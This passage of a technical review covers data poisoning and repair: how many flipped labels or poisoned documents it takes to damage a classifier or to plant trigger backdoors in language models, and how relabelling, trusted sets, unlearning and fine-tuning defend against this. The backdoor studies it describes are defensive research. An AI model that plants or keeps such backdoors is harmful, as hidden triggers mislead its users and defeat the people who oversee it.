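If a classifier gets every example of a class wrong, its overall accuracy therefore falls by at most that class's share of the test set. For trucks this is 2.7 percentage points, which an engineer could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

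Dahme writes that the bound holds whatever the network or the attack, but it does require the other classes to be unaffected. An attack on trucks that also made predictions for buses worse could lower overall accuracy by more. The bound also depends on the make-up of the test set. If the test set had equal numbers of all six vehicles, misclassifying the trucks could lower overall accuracy by up to 16.7 points. An engineer who checks each class's accuracy separately would see the problem at once.

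The experiment is weaker evidence than its headline figure suggests, because the training set had only about 182 trucks, so the 48 flips changed 26% of the class. Dahme acknowledges this, and explains that too few correctly labelled trucks were left for the network to learn what a truck sounds like. But about 134 were left, not many fewer than the number of bicycle recordings. Trucks may instead sound so much like some of the 8,100 cars that a modest number of flips was enough to produce the result. Deleting the 48 recordings instead of relabelling them would help to separate these explanations, but Dahme doesn't report such a test.

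The unchanged accuracy is also odd. If the clean network had recognised most trucks, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. Either it already misclassified many trucks in some other way, or improvements in other classes happened to cancel the loss. The network was not very good anyway, since always answering "car" would have scored 84.4%. The largest attack also supposedly relabelled 192 trucks, more than the training set contained.

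Rare classes are still attractive to an attacker because there are few correct labels to outweigh and because failing on the class barely changes the classifier's overall score.

### Flips aimed at a single input

An attacker who cares about only one prediction, such as the decision on his own loan application, can succeed with even fewer flips. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest label flips needed for a linear classifier to give a chosen test input the attacker's label. In one case, flipping two of about 1,400 training labels was enough for a handwritten "0" to be classified as a "4".

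Finding the exact minimum number of flips is NP-complete, so Gupta and colleagues calculated an upper bound. They train a classifier on the original data plus many copies of the target input, all with the attacker's label. If the resulting classifier gives the target that label, they count the original labels it gets wrong. Flipping those labels produces a dataset that this classifier fits perfectly. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels, for handwritten digits, to about 31%, for loan applications.

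But training may not find a classifier that fits the flipped data and gives the target the attacker's label. Gupta and colleagues checked by flipping the labels and training again. On the digits, where an average of 11 flips should have been enough, the retrained classifier gave the target the attacker's label only 17% of the time. On the five datasets where the average number of flips was about 4% of the labels or less, the attack succeeded between 17% and 55% of the time. On the eight datasets where the average was above 12%, it succeeded at least 93% of the time. So a lucky or well-informed attacker can succeed with very few flips, but a reliable attack with this method took many more.

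### Count or share?

So far, we have mostly measured the size of an attack as a share of a dataset or class, but research on language models has cast doubt on whether that is the right measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. As is normal, they trained the bigger models on more text, so the largest got over 20 times as much as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input.

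The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but didn't work at all with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share needed fell more than 20-fold while the count stayed the same. To separate the effect of more text from that of a bigger model, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and got similar results.

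They found a similar result when they trained finished models further on a small dataset. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

The required number of poisoned examples is constant only while the training set-up stays the same. In the German experiment, making the training steps smaller raised it from 20 to 90. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the end of another model's training run, they needed more of it if the model had first trained on more clean data. The number also varies with the behaviour the attacker wants. *SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors in a model that can operate software tools, and none worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when the poison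 was nearly half of the data.

In Diochnos's argument about chosen flips, the damage depends on the share of labels flipped. If the dataset in the earlier example grows from 10,000 examples to a million and still has 100 groups, the attacker needs 5,001 flips to win a group instead of 51. Making the classifier wrong on 10% of inputs then takes about 50,000 flips, and the 510 that were enough before would have no effect.

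The two results are compatible, because clean data counteracts a flipped label much more than it counteracts a trigger. In logistic regression, an example contributes to the gradient for a weight only if that weight's feature is nonzero in the example. Suppose one feature records whether the trigger is present. It is zero in every clean example, so clean examples contribute nothing to the gradient for its weight, however many there are. An ordinary email with a flipped label has no such feature of its own, so every correctly labelled email that uses the same words counteracts it.

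For a classifier, then, it is useful to compare the number of poisoned examples with the number of correct ones that affect the same prediction. In an attack on the truck class, it is mainly the correctly labelled trucks that counteract the poisoned examples, so the poisoned share of that class matters more than the poisoned share of the dataset. Only a handful of similar examples may counteract an attack on one unusual input. Almost no correct examples counteract a backdoor with a rare trigger, and the finding about language models probably carries over best to that case.

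This still rests mostly on reasoning about how training works. Khan and Abusaqer kept their training sets at 8,000 pictures, and Dahme also used a dataset of fixed size. The number and share of flipped labels therefore rose together in both experiments, so neither can separate their effects. Under the lethal dose conjecture, a proposed rule for how much poison a classifier can withstand, the tolerable number of poisoned examples also rises with the size of the dataset.

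The distinction matters when collecting more data to dilute the poison. Extra truck recordings with correct labels would directly counteract the 48 wrong ones, but a million extra car recordings would not help the network recognise trucks and might make matters worse.

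## How many correct examples does it take to repair a poisoned class?

A defender who discovers a poisoned class can either add new, correctly labelled examples or correct the wrong labels already in the data, and then train the classifier again. Correcting labels takes far fewer changes, but somebody has to find the wrong ones first.

### Adding and correcting

Suppose a class has $n$ examples in total, $m$ of them are mislabelled, and the defender can tolerate a wrong share of at most $q$. Adding $a$ correct examples leaves the $m$ wrong labels in place but makes the class larger, so the defender needs

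$$\frac{m}{n+a}\le q,\qquad\text{or}\qquad a\ge\frac{m}{q}-n.$$

Correcting $c$ labels keeps the class the same size and leaves $m-c$ labels wrong, so

$$\frac{m-c}{n}\le q,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c\ge m-qn.$$

Reaching a target of $q$ always takes $1/q$ times as many additions as corrections. One correction has the same effect as ten additions when the target is 10%, and as a hundred when it is 1%.

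| | Heavy poisoning | Light poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among 1,000 | 600 | 50 |
| Tolerable share | 10% | 1% |
| Correct examples to add | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Labels to correct | 500 | 40 |
| Random inspections needed to find them | about 833 | about 800 |

The last row assumes that the defender checks labels at random. In the heavily poisoned class, 60% of the inspected labels are wrong, so 500 corrections take about 500 / 0.6 = 833 inspections. In the lightly poisoned class, only 5% are wrong, so 40 corrections take about 40 / 0.05 = 800 inspections. The totals are close because a defender who checks at random has to inspect about four-fifths of a class to find about four-fifths of its wrong labels, whatever share of the labels is wrong.

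Reaching a bare majority takes far fewer added examples. In the heavily poisoned class, 201 additions would give 601 correct labels against 600 wrong ones, which is enough for a classifier that follows the majority. In the lightly poisoned class, correct labels already have a large majority, so by this standard it needs no repair.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas count every example equally, but an attacker can concentrate the wrong labels in one part of the class. Suppose all 50 wrong labels in the lightly poisoned class fall on a group of 60 similar examples. Then 95% of the labels in the class are correct, but only 17% of those in the group are. If the defender adds 4,000 correct examples spread evenly over the class, about 240 land in the group. Wrong labels then make up 1% of the class but still 17% of the group. Adding 41 correct examples directly to the group would be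 enough to give it a correct majority, whereas it would take about 680 if they were spread evenly over the class.

The inspection figures also assume that the defender can draw examples from the poisoned class. This is harder after a label flip, because a truck relabelled as a car is now grouped with the cars. If 50 of 1,000 trucks are labelled "car", alongside 5,000 real cars, only about 1% of the "car" labels are wrong. Finding 40 of the mislabelled trucks at random would take about 4,000 inspections instead of 800.

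Inspectors make mistakes too. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) assumes that every wrong label it detects gets the right one, but acknowledges that real relabelling can fail to correct errors or add new ones. Suppose a share $s$ of the labels is wrong and an inspector errs at rate $e$. A random inspection fixes a wrong label with probability $s(1-e)$ and spoils a correct one with probability $(1-s)e$, so the average gain is

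$$s(1-e)-(1-s)e=s-e.$$

In the lightly poisoned class, an inspector who errs 5% of the time adds no correct labels on net. One who errs 2% of the time adds a net 3 correct labels per 100 inspections, but can't reduce the share of wrong labels below 2%, even by checking every example.

If a share $e$ of the added examples is also mislabelled, the number needed rises to $(m-qn)/(q-e)$. With a target of 1%, an error rate of 0.5% in the additions doubles the number needed from 4,000 to 8,000.

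### How much relabelling helps in practice

Defenders can inspect fewer labels by checking the most suspicious ones first. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) train a classifier on the faulty data and use it to rank the labels. An example ranks high if the classifier's prediction strongly disagrees with the example's label, and lower if the classifier is unsure how to classify it. People then work down the list, adding labels to each example until one label has a majority.

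They simulated this on 26,684 chest X-rays with about 12.6% wrong labels and on small photographs with 15%. To get 90% of the labels right, the ranking needed about a third as many new labels as random checking on the X-rays and 40% as many on the photographs. If the lightly poisoned class allowed a similar reduction, it would need about 300 inspections instead of 800. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (2025) reports even better targeting for classifiers that judge whether software tests pass. With its method, people typically had to relabel only slightly more tests than were mislabelled.

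But ranking works only if the classifier has learned mostly correct labels. In the heavily poisoned class, where 600 of 1,000 labels are wrong, it would probably learn the attacker's labels and mark the correct ones as suspicious. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that random selection can be better when wrong labels outnumber right ones.

The best evidence on speed comes from learning curves, which plot accuracy against the labelling budget spent. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Al Forhad and Shi, 2026) started with 100 labelled handwritten digits and requested more labels in rounds from an annotator who made mistakes. In one test the mistakes followed a pattern, such as confusing 1 with 7, which resembles an attack on a class more than evenly spread noise does. All the strategies tested had the same budget, and three spent part of it rechecking old labels.

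| How the budget was spent | Round 1 | Round 15 | Round 25 | Round 35 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels only | 16.78% | 36.49% | 47.87% | 68.45% | 70.14% |
| Some rechecking, at random | 16.78% | 44.22% | 58.36% | 77.33% | 74.21% |
| Some rechecking, chosen by ActiveLab | 16.78% | 33.90% | 72.77% | 83.86% | 83.67% |
| Some rechecking, chosen by the paper's method | 16.78% | 47.92% | 68.17% | 81.89% | 84.86% |

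Targeted rechecking ended about 14 points ahead of buying new labels alone. The paper's method and the older ActiveLab performed similarly, so the results support targeting more strongly than they support either method in particular. The gain from random rechecking is odd because the same annotator did the rechecking, so $s$ and $e$ should have been about equal and the average gain about zero. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

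A partial repair can still be useful. With 30% of the labels wrong at random, the targeted method eventually corrected 39% of the wrong labels on the digits and reached 95% accuracy, while random rechecking corrected 11% and reached 88%. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) found something similar for language tasks, where reserving part of the budget to double-check examples that the model got wrong matched or beat the alternatives.

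Khanal, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks*, report much larger savings. They gave random wrong labels to 70% of 15,924 tissue images, then matched the score of a classifier trained on clean labels after relabelling only 300. Their method first separates labels that look trustworthy from the rest, so it doesn't have to correct them all. On 17,731 pictures of skin conditions with 40% wrong labels, it had to relabel 3,152.

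These numbers probably don't carry over to a deliberate attack. The tissue images had nine classes and the wrong labels were spread over eight of them, so each wrong class received less than 9% of a class's images, while 30% kept the correct label. An attacker could give the other 70% the same wrong label, making it more common than the correct one. The simulated expert also never made a mistake, and the clean-label score that the 300 corrections matched was a fairly imprecise target, averaging 0.894 with a reported spread of 0.12.

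Software can correct labels without human input, but it leaves many errors. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) reports that its correction method raised a classifier's accuracy from 71.17% to 75.50%. The method in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) reduced the error rate of labels written by language models from about 40% to about 32%, so roughly four in five errors remained.

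### Quick repairs and slow ones

Repair is quickest when an attack has visibly damaged a whole class, because the defender knows where to look and almost any correct example of that class helps. It is also quicker if the classifier starts from a network that has already learned useful features from other data, because it then has less to learn from the labels. Bernhardt and colleagues mislabelled 30% of 5,000 training photographs. The accuracy of a network trained from scratch fell from 73.6% to 64.1%, and relabelling about a third of the photographs brought it back to between 68.3% and 70.9%, depending on how they chose which ones to relabel. The accuracy of a network that had first learned from unlabelled photographs fell only from 80.7% to 78.7%, and the same amount of relabelling brought it back to 80.3%.

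New examples help most near the damage, as the group of 60 showed. *SAGE*, which uses verified clean examples to find poisoned ones, gives some indirect support for this, because how those examples were distributed over the classes mattered more than how many there were.

Adding correct data can be a very slow way to repair a memorised point, because thousands of correct examples elsewhere may leave the memorised prediction wrong. If the defender can find the one bad example, correcting or deleting it and retraining from scratch works much better.

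Rare classes are slow to repair because new examples are hard to get. Trucks made up 2.7% of Dahme's traffic recordings. At that rate, collecting 5,000 new trucks would mean recording about 185,000 vehicles. Methods that look for wrong labels can also mistake rare examples for mislabelled ones, because a classifier fits rare examples badly even when their labels are right. In the skin data with half the labels wrong, Khanal and colleagues found that a standard method tended to discard correctly labelled examples of dermatofibroma, a rare benign growth. Their improved method still had a recall of only 0.10 for that class.

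### When the attacker keeps adding poison

Many classifiers are retrained repeatedly on new data. If that data comes from a hostile source, each retraining gives the attacker another opportunity to poison the classifier. *Curie* (2016), which proposes a defence for support vector machines, describes a system that stores incoming data and retrains after a fixed interval or when performance drops.

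Under the addition formula, each new wrong example requires $1/q-1$ new correct ones to keep the wrong share at $q$. If an attacker adds 100 wrong examples a week, the defender must add 900 correct ones a week to hold the share at 10%, or 9,900 to hold it at 1%. Blocking the attacker's source usually takes less work than adding that many correct examples.

Theory gives a similar rate for some clean-label attacks. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, consider an attacker who adds up to $t$ correctly labelled examples to change a chosen prediction. They want only a small share ε of inputs to be open to such an attack. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of clean examples that is enough grows as

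$$\frac{d\,t}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. For some families, no algorithm can do with substantially fewer. Doubling the poison therefore roughly doubles the clean data needed, as it does the total $m/q$ in the simple formula. The result depends on choosing a suitable learning algorithm, so it doesn't mean that adding this much data to an existing system will protect it.

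Defenders can benefit from waiting, though. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) considers people who subtly alter their photographs before posting them, to stop companies from using them to train face recognition. They can't adapt a posted photograph to a training method invented later. A company can keep the old photographs, wait for a method that resists the alterations, and then ignore newer photographs until it can handle those too. This would be harder with a spam filter, which needs recent mail to recognise recent spam.

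If an attacker can easily add examples, the number added is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) instead measures how early the poisoning began and how long it lasted, since an attacker can't now poison data collected last year. These measures help only if the defender has trustworthy dates for the training examples.

### Why clean examples can leave a backdoor intact

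Ordinary clean data doesn't directly counteract a backdoor, because none of it contains the trigger. If the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign, correctly labelled images of stop signs with that sticker would counteract it, but the defender has to know about the sticker to make them.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network that could already read handwritten digits with about 97% accuracy. They then trained it on 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each labelled "7" and marked with a trigger, a white square in the bottom right corner. The training data also included 2,000 correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the trigger. Half of these had a white square in the bottom left corner, so that the network couldn't treat any white square as a sign of a 7.

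The poisoned network classified 83.5% of test pictures of 0 to 4 as 7, even without the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues added the trigger to pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7.

Then they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the trigger. This removed the visible error, but adding the trigger to those digits still almost always produced a "7". The trigger now also worked on 60.5% of the test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. A defender who tested the repaired network only on digits without the trigger would think the repair had worked.

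More training doesn't explain the increase. Every run took 1,500 steps, so the network saw each poisoned picture about 38 times without the clean data and only about 8 times with it. The effect also depended on which clean data was added. When Clarke and colleagues instead added the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the trigger's success rate on those digits fell to 6.2%.

Logistic regression shows how this can happen. In an invented example, a classifier decides whether a picture is a 7 by adding a score for the digit's shape to a score for the trigger, if there is one. The total must be about 2.2 to give the label "7" a probability of 90%. With poisoned examples alone, the shape might contribute 2.0 and the trigger 0.2, since the two always appear together and either can explain the label. Clean examples of the same digits then lower the shape score to −2.2, a 10% probability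 of "7". To fit the poisoned examples as before, the trigger score has to rise to 4.4.

The trigger can now change other predictions. Suppose a picture of an 8 also has a score of −2.2. Adding the trigger used to raise its probability of being a 7 from 10% to about 12%, but now it raises it to 90%. The clean examples increased the trigger's weight indirectly, by ruling out the other explanation for the poisoned labels.

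Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a similar regression model, which they treat as a hypothesis. They also saw the effect in language models. They told a copy of a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. After they trained the original model on these lists, it never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps did not have this effect.

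This finding has limits. With only 50 poisoned digits, the trigger's success rate on 5, 6, 8 and 9 fell from 13.0% to 9.3% as the number of clean pictures rose from 5,000 to 9,000. The network was small and the experimenters designed the data, so it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary repairs.

Further training on clean data removes some backdoors. A neural network uses many of the same weights for the trigger and for ordinary features, so updating those weights on clean data can also damage the backdoor. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that this training generally worked when the poison share was at least 10%, but mostly failed at 5% or less. The smaller attacks were harder to remove, the opposite of what the addition formula predicts.

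Repair can also require an impractical amount of clean data. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023), 2,000 poisoned pictures planted a backdoor in a network trained on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs. Removing the backdoor completely by further training took about 512,000 clean pictures, or roughly 256 for every poisoned one.

Results also vary a lot between set-ups. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found that further training on clean data removed a backdoor in all 11 runs of a standard benchmark, but in only one of eight runs of their own experiment. They also show that a rise in ordinary accuracy is poor evidence of repair. With one of the benchmark's training schedules, three defences based on further training raised the accuracy of practically unpoisoned networks by an average of 1.84 points, because the original training had left room for improvement.

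Clean pictures can also come with poisoned labels. In distillation, engineers train a new network to copy an old one's predictions, usually on clean pictures, so if the old network is poisoned, it supplies the labels. Distillation tends to remove artificial triggers, because the clean pictures don't contain them. But Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, changed only labels to build a backdoor from patterns that occur naturally in clean pictures. It still succeeded more than 96% of the time after distillation.

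### How long a repair takes

Few studies directly measure how long a full repair takes. Most count labels or training steps instead, and start after the defender knows something is wrong.

Detection may take longest, since overall accuracy can hide a targeted attack or a backdoor. Wrong labels in the test set make detection harder. Bernhardt and colleagues compared two classifiers with true accuracies of 69.9% and 65.8%. On a test set with 40% wrong labels, they scored 45.9% and 46.5% respectively, so an engineer would have picked the worse one. Relabelling 10% of the test set was enough to put the better classifier narrowly ahead. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test labels first, which would also help a defender check whether a repair has worked.

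Labelling time depends on who can do the work. If a label takes ten seconds, 833 inspections take a little over two hours and 5,000 new labels take about 14 hours, not counting the time to collect the examples. X-rays need specialists to label them, and difficult ones need several. Software extracted the labels for a public collection of 112,000 chest X-rays from medical reports, and expert radiologists later reviewed only about 4,500 of the images.

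Retraining can take minutes for a small classifier and much longer for a large one, and the time needed to wear down a backdoor is hard to predict. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model using three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. With all three, the backdoor worked almost every time at first. They then trained the models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoors faded slowly and at different rates, and one faded faster than another at first but was later the stronger of the two. A defender would have to keep testing with the trigger to know when to stop retraining.

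## What can a small trusted set do that adding examples cannot?

A trusted set is a small set of examples whose labels the defender has verified. If the defender mixes it into the training data, it helps only by outnumbering the wrong labels, like any other correct examples. The defender can also use it to measure how the other labels went wrong or to repair a trained network, and both can take far fewer examples.

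### Measuring the flips

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, introduced a method named Gold Loss Correction. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted examples in the usual way, so that it learns to predict the recorded labels, including the wrong ones.
2. Run this classifier on the trusted examples of each class and average its predicted probabilities. The averages estimate how often each true class receives each label.
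3. Train a new classifier to predict the true label. For untrusted examples, convert its output into a prediction of the recorded label before computing the loss. For trusted examples, use its output directly.

The averages from step 2 form a matrix with one row for each true class and one column for each recorded label:

$$\hat C_{ij}=\frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{x\in A_i}\hat p(\tilde y=j\mid x),$$

where $A_i$ is the set of trusted examples of class $i$ and $\hat p(\tilde y=j\mid x)$ is the first classifier's probability that input $x$ has the recorded label $j$.

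Suppose the two classes are trucks and cars. On average, the first classifier gives trusted trucks a 40% probability of the label "truck" and a 60% probability of "car". For trusted cars the averages are 10% and 90%, so the matrix is

$$\hat C=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.6\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the new classifier gives a picture a probability $s$ of really being a truck, the predicted probability that its recorded label is "truck" is

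$$0.4s+0.1(1-s)=0.1+0.3s.$$

Among pictures that clearly show trucks, 40% are labelled "truck". An ordinary classifier would fit that 40% directly and predict "car". The new classifier can fit it only with $s=1$, so it predicts "truck". After training, the defender discards the matrix and uses $s$ as the prediction.

The correction works even though most of the truck labels are wrong. Under the addition formula, a class of 1,000 examples with the same 60% share of wrong labels needs 5,000 new examples to bring that share down to 10%. A trusted set of 100 trucks would usually be enough to estimate the 60% to within about 10 percentage points, however many trucks the dataset contains. The correction fails if the two rows of the matrix are equal, because the recorded label then carries no information about the true class.

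Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 trusted pictures, 5% of the training set. They raised the share of corrupted labels from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points and averaged the test error across all levels. They ran the test once with all the flips in a class going to a single other class, and once with random labels that spread the errors evenly over the classes.

| Method | Average error, flips to one class | Average error, evenly spread |
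|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53.3% | 31.9% |
| Training on the trusted set alone | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| Matrix estimated without trusted examples | 38.6% | 9.1% |
| Gold Loss Correction | 6.6% | 9.0% |

The uncorrected network also trained on the 2,500 trusted pictures, mixed in with the rest, so the difference between 53.3% and 6.6% comes from how the method used those pictures.

But the average exaggerates the benefit against a modest attack. When more than half of a class has the same wrong label, an uncorrected network learns that label. A network that made no errors below that point and got everything wrong above it would average about 50% error, so most of the 53.3% probably comes from very heavy poisoning.

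The older method in the third row of the table assumes that the pictures the first classifier most confidently puts in a class really belong there. It did as well as Gold Loss Correction when the errors were evenly spread. But if most trucks are labelled "car" and most cars are labelled "truck", the data look the same as a correct dataset in which the two words have swapped meanings, and only examples with verified labels can settle which is right.

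Increasing the trusted share of the data from 5% to 25% reduced the average error for flips to one class only slightly, from 6.6% to 6.1%.

### When flips depend on the input

Using one matrix for the whole dataset assumes that every truck is equally likely to have its label flipped. An attacker can break this assumption by choosing which trucks to relabel. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trucks are red, and the attacker relabels all the red ones as cars and changes nothing else. The matrix correctly shows that 10% of trucks have the label "car". But every red truck in the untrusted data has that label, so the corrected classifier still learns that red trucks are cars.

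The trusted set may contain a few red trucks, but they don't help much. If there are ten, and the network treats red trucks as a separate group, it gives a red truck only about a 10% probability of being a truck. The defender would learn more from the first classifier's individual predictions than from their average, which hides the fact that it would call those ten trucks cars and get the other trusted trucks right.

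The matrix would also miss a backdoor, because the first classifier would label trusted examples without the trigger correctly.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested a milder violation of the assumption. They drew labels from the predictions of a partly trained network, so the label errors depended on the picture, and only 40% of the labels were correct. With 5% of CIFAR-10 trusted, the correction reduced the classification error from 27.1% to 21.9%, but with 1% trusted, the reduction was only from 28.3% to 26.9%. No attacker chose these label errors, so a deliberate attack could shrink the benefit further.

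Newer methods correct each label separately. In *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026) train a main network with two outputs, one for the true label and one for the recorded label. They run it on a set of correctly labelled pictures to estimate which labels the faulty process would have given them. A second, much smaller network learns to recover the true label from this estimate and the main network's internal representation of the picture. They use the second network to correct the untrusted labels, train the main network on them, and repeat. Each corrected label is a weighted mix of the original label and all corrections so far, which limits the damage from one bad round.

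One study compared methods on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 clean pictures and flipping 40% of the training labels in a way that depended on the picture. At the end of training, the study's own method reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for a newer matrix method and 54.5% for an uncorrected network. The uncorrected network had reached 82.7% earlier in training, before it memorised many of the wrong labels. A defender who used the clean pictures to decide when to stop training might therefore get much of the benefit without correcting any labels.

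The advantage is less clear with natural errors. Both papers also used Clothing1M, which has a million shop pictures with unreliable labels and about 50,000 with labels checked by people. Lin and colleagues reached 80.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported 80.7% eight years earlier, though with a different network and by training directly on the checked labels. The more recent *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* still uses a matrix, but estimates it from examples that an algorithm, not a person, has classified as clean. An attack that made the algorithm accept poisoned examples would distort the matrix too.

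Correcting each label separately should help with the red trucks, because the small network can use the picture as well as the label. The network still needs some red trucks in the clean set to learn from.

### Repair when only some of the poison is known

Sometimes the defender has a trained network and has found some, but not all, of the poisoned examples. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen training examples from a trained network. Researchers developed them mainly for privacy, where the people who ask for deletion specify exactly which data to remove. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case in which much of the harmful data is unidentified.

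The experiments used two attacks on CIFAR-10. The first was a simple backdoor that added a small white patch to 500 pictures, 1% of the training set, and gave them all the same label. The second swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, which changed 10% of the training set. Each repair method then received a random sample of 10% to 100% of the poisoned examples.

For the backdoor, deleting the identified examples and retraining from scratch didn't help until the defender had found more than 80% of the poisoned pictures. Deleting 80% leaves 100, which were enough to teach the network the trigger. This fits the earlier finding that clean data barely counteracts a rare trigger.

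Retraining worked better on the swapped labels, and accuracy rose steadily as the defender found more of them. The training set initially had 2,500 cats labelled "cat" and 2,500 labelled "dog". Deleting even a fifth of the wrong labels gives the correct label a majority, 2,500 to 2,000.

Selective Synaptic Dampening edits a network's weights without retraining it. It compares how much each weight affects the loss on the identified poison with how much it affects the loss on the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights that matter unusually much for the poison. With only 10% of the poison identified, or 50 pictures, it removed the backdoor. But it lowered accuracy on pictures without the trigger by about nine percentage points, and it failed completely on the swapped labels.

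Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network stores each attack. In the backdoored network, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important for the poison as for the other data. In the network trained on swapped labels, the highest ratio was below 200, and no small group of weights stood out. Shrinking a few weights can remove the backdoored network's learned response to a white patch, but confusion between cats and dogs is spread across the network.

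Repair can be easier when there are only two classes, because pushing the network away from a wrong label moves it towards the right one. With ten classes, it could move to any of eight other wrong labels instead. On a set of medical images with two labels, a method that pushes the network away from the recorded labels of the identified poisoned examples worked well even when much of the poison was unidentified.

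These tests assume that the identified examples are a random sample of the poison and include no clean examples. A real label audit would probably find the most obvious poison first and could miss a whole type of it.

Even finding all the poisoned examples doesn't guarantee a good repair. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods, assuming that the defender had identified every poisoned example. The results still varied widely with the attack and its settings. After a label-flipping attack on CIFAR-10, one method left a network that put every image in the same class.

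Some newer methods deal with wrong labels or need less information about the poison. *SAP* (Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024) uses examples that the network already fits well to find the patterns of internal activity that correct data produce, then changes the weights once to weaken other patterns. On CIFAR-10 with 25% of labels flipped at random, this raised accuracy from 79.5% to 85.5%, while retraining on only the correct labels gave 92.5%. Selective Synaptic Dampening gave no gain, but ordinary further training on 5,000 examples reached 85.2%, so SAP added little in this test. Its advantage over further training was larger when the flips were spread unevenly over the classes, with 86.3% against 82.8%.

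Kodge and colleagues call the examples they use trusted, but nobody verified their labels. A network also fits poisoned examples well once it has memorised them, so a backdoored picture could end up in the trusted set.

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, consider a defender who no longer has the training data but collects a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption. The method builds on task arithmetic, which treats the change in a network's weights from learning something as a quantity that can be added or subtracted. The defender uses the small set to estimate the change that the corruption caused, then subtracts that estimate from the weights. The defender must already know what kind of corruption to imitate, which is difficult when the trigger is secret.

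In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reset the weights most closely tied to the known poison to new starting values, then train the network further on the remaining data. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, this repaired the network well when only ten had been identified, even though the other 90 were still in the data used for further training. On a backdoor in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, an older method worked better but took much more computation.

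### Removing a backdoor with clean examples

A defender who suspects a backdoor but hasn't found any of the poison can still use clean examples to repair the network. The simplest method is fine-tuning, the further training described earlier. Fine-pruning first removes the parts of the network that are least active on clean inputs, since the trigger may depend on them, and then fine-tunes the rest. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity.

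Success depends heavily on the attack. In benchmark runs by Xu and colleagues, these three methods removed a simple patch backdoor every time, but they succeeded in only one of 69 runs against four other backdoors, including one made to look like a reflection in the picture. A repair method that has worked only on the simplest trigger is therefore unproven against the others.

A backdoor can remain in a model even if attacks rarely succeed after repair. In an extreme example, *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes a repair that cut the attack success rate on a language model to 0%. Training the repaired model for one pass over five poisoned examples brought the rate back to 100%, while the same training left a never-poisoned model at 0%.

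An attacker may be able to revive a backdoor without further training. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested repaired traffic-sign classifiers against an attacker who adjusts the trigger after the repair. With the paper's own repair method, the revived attack still succeeded at least half the time in half of the tests. More thorough removal often reduced accuracy on clean pictures in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), especially against more sophisticated attacks.

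The repairs themselves cause part of this loss in accuracy. Xu and colleagues applied the same repairs to networks trained on practically no poison, and accuracy usually fell there too. The loss depended heavily on the size of the clean set. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 percentage points with 1% of the training data, but by only 0.28 points with all of it.

### Losses hidden in single classes

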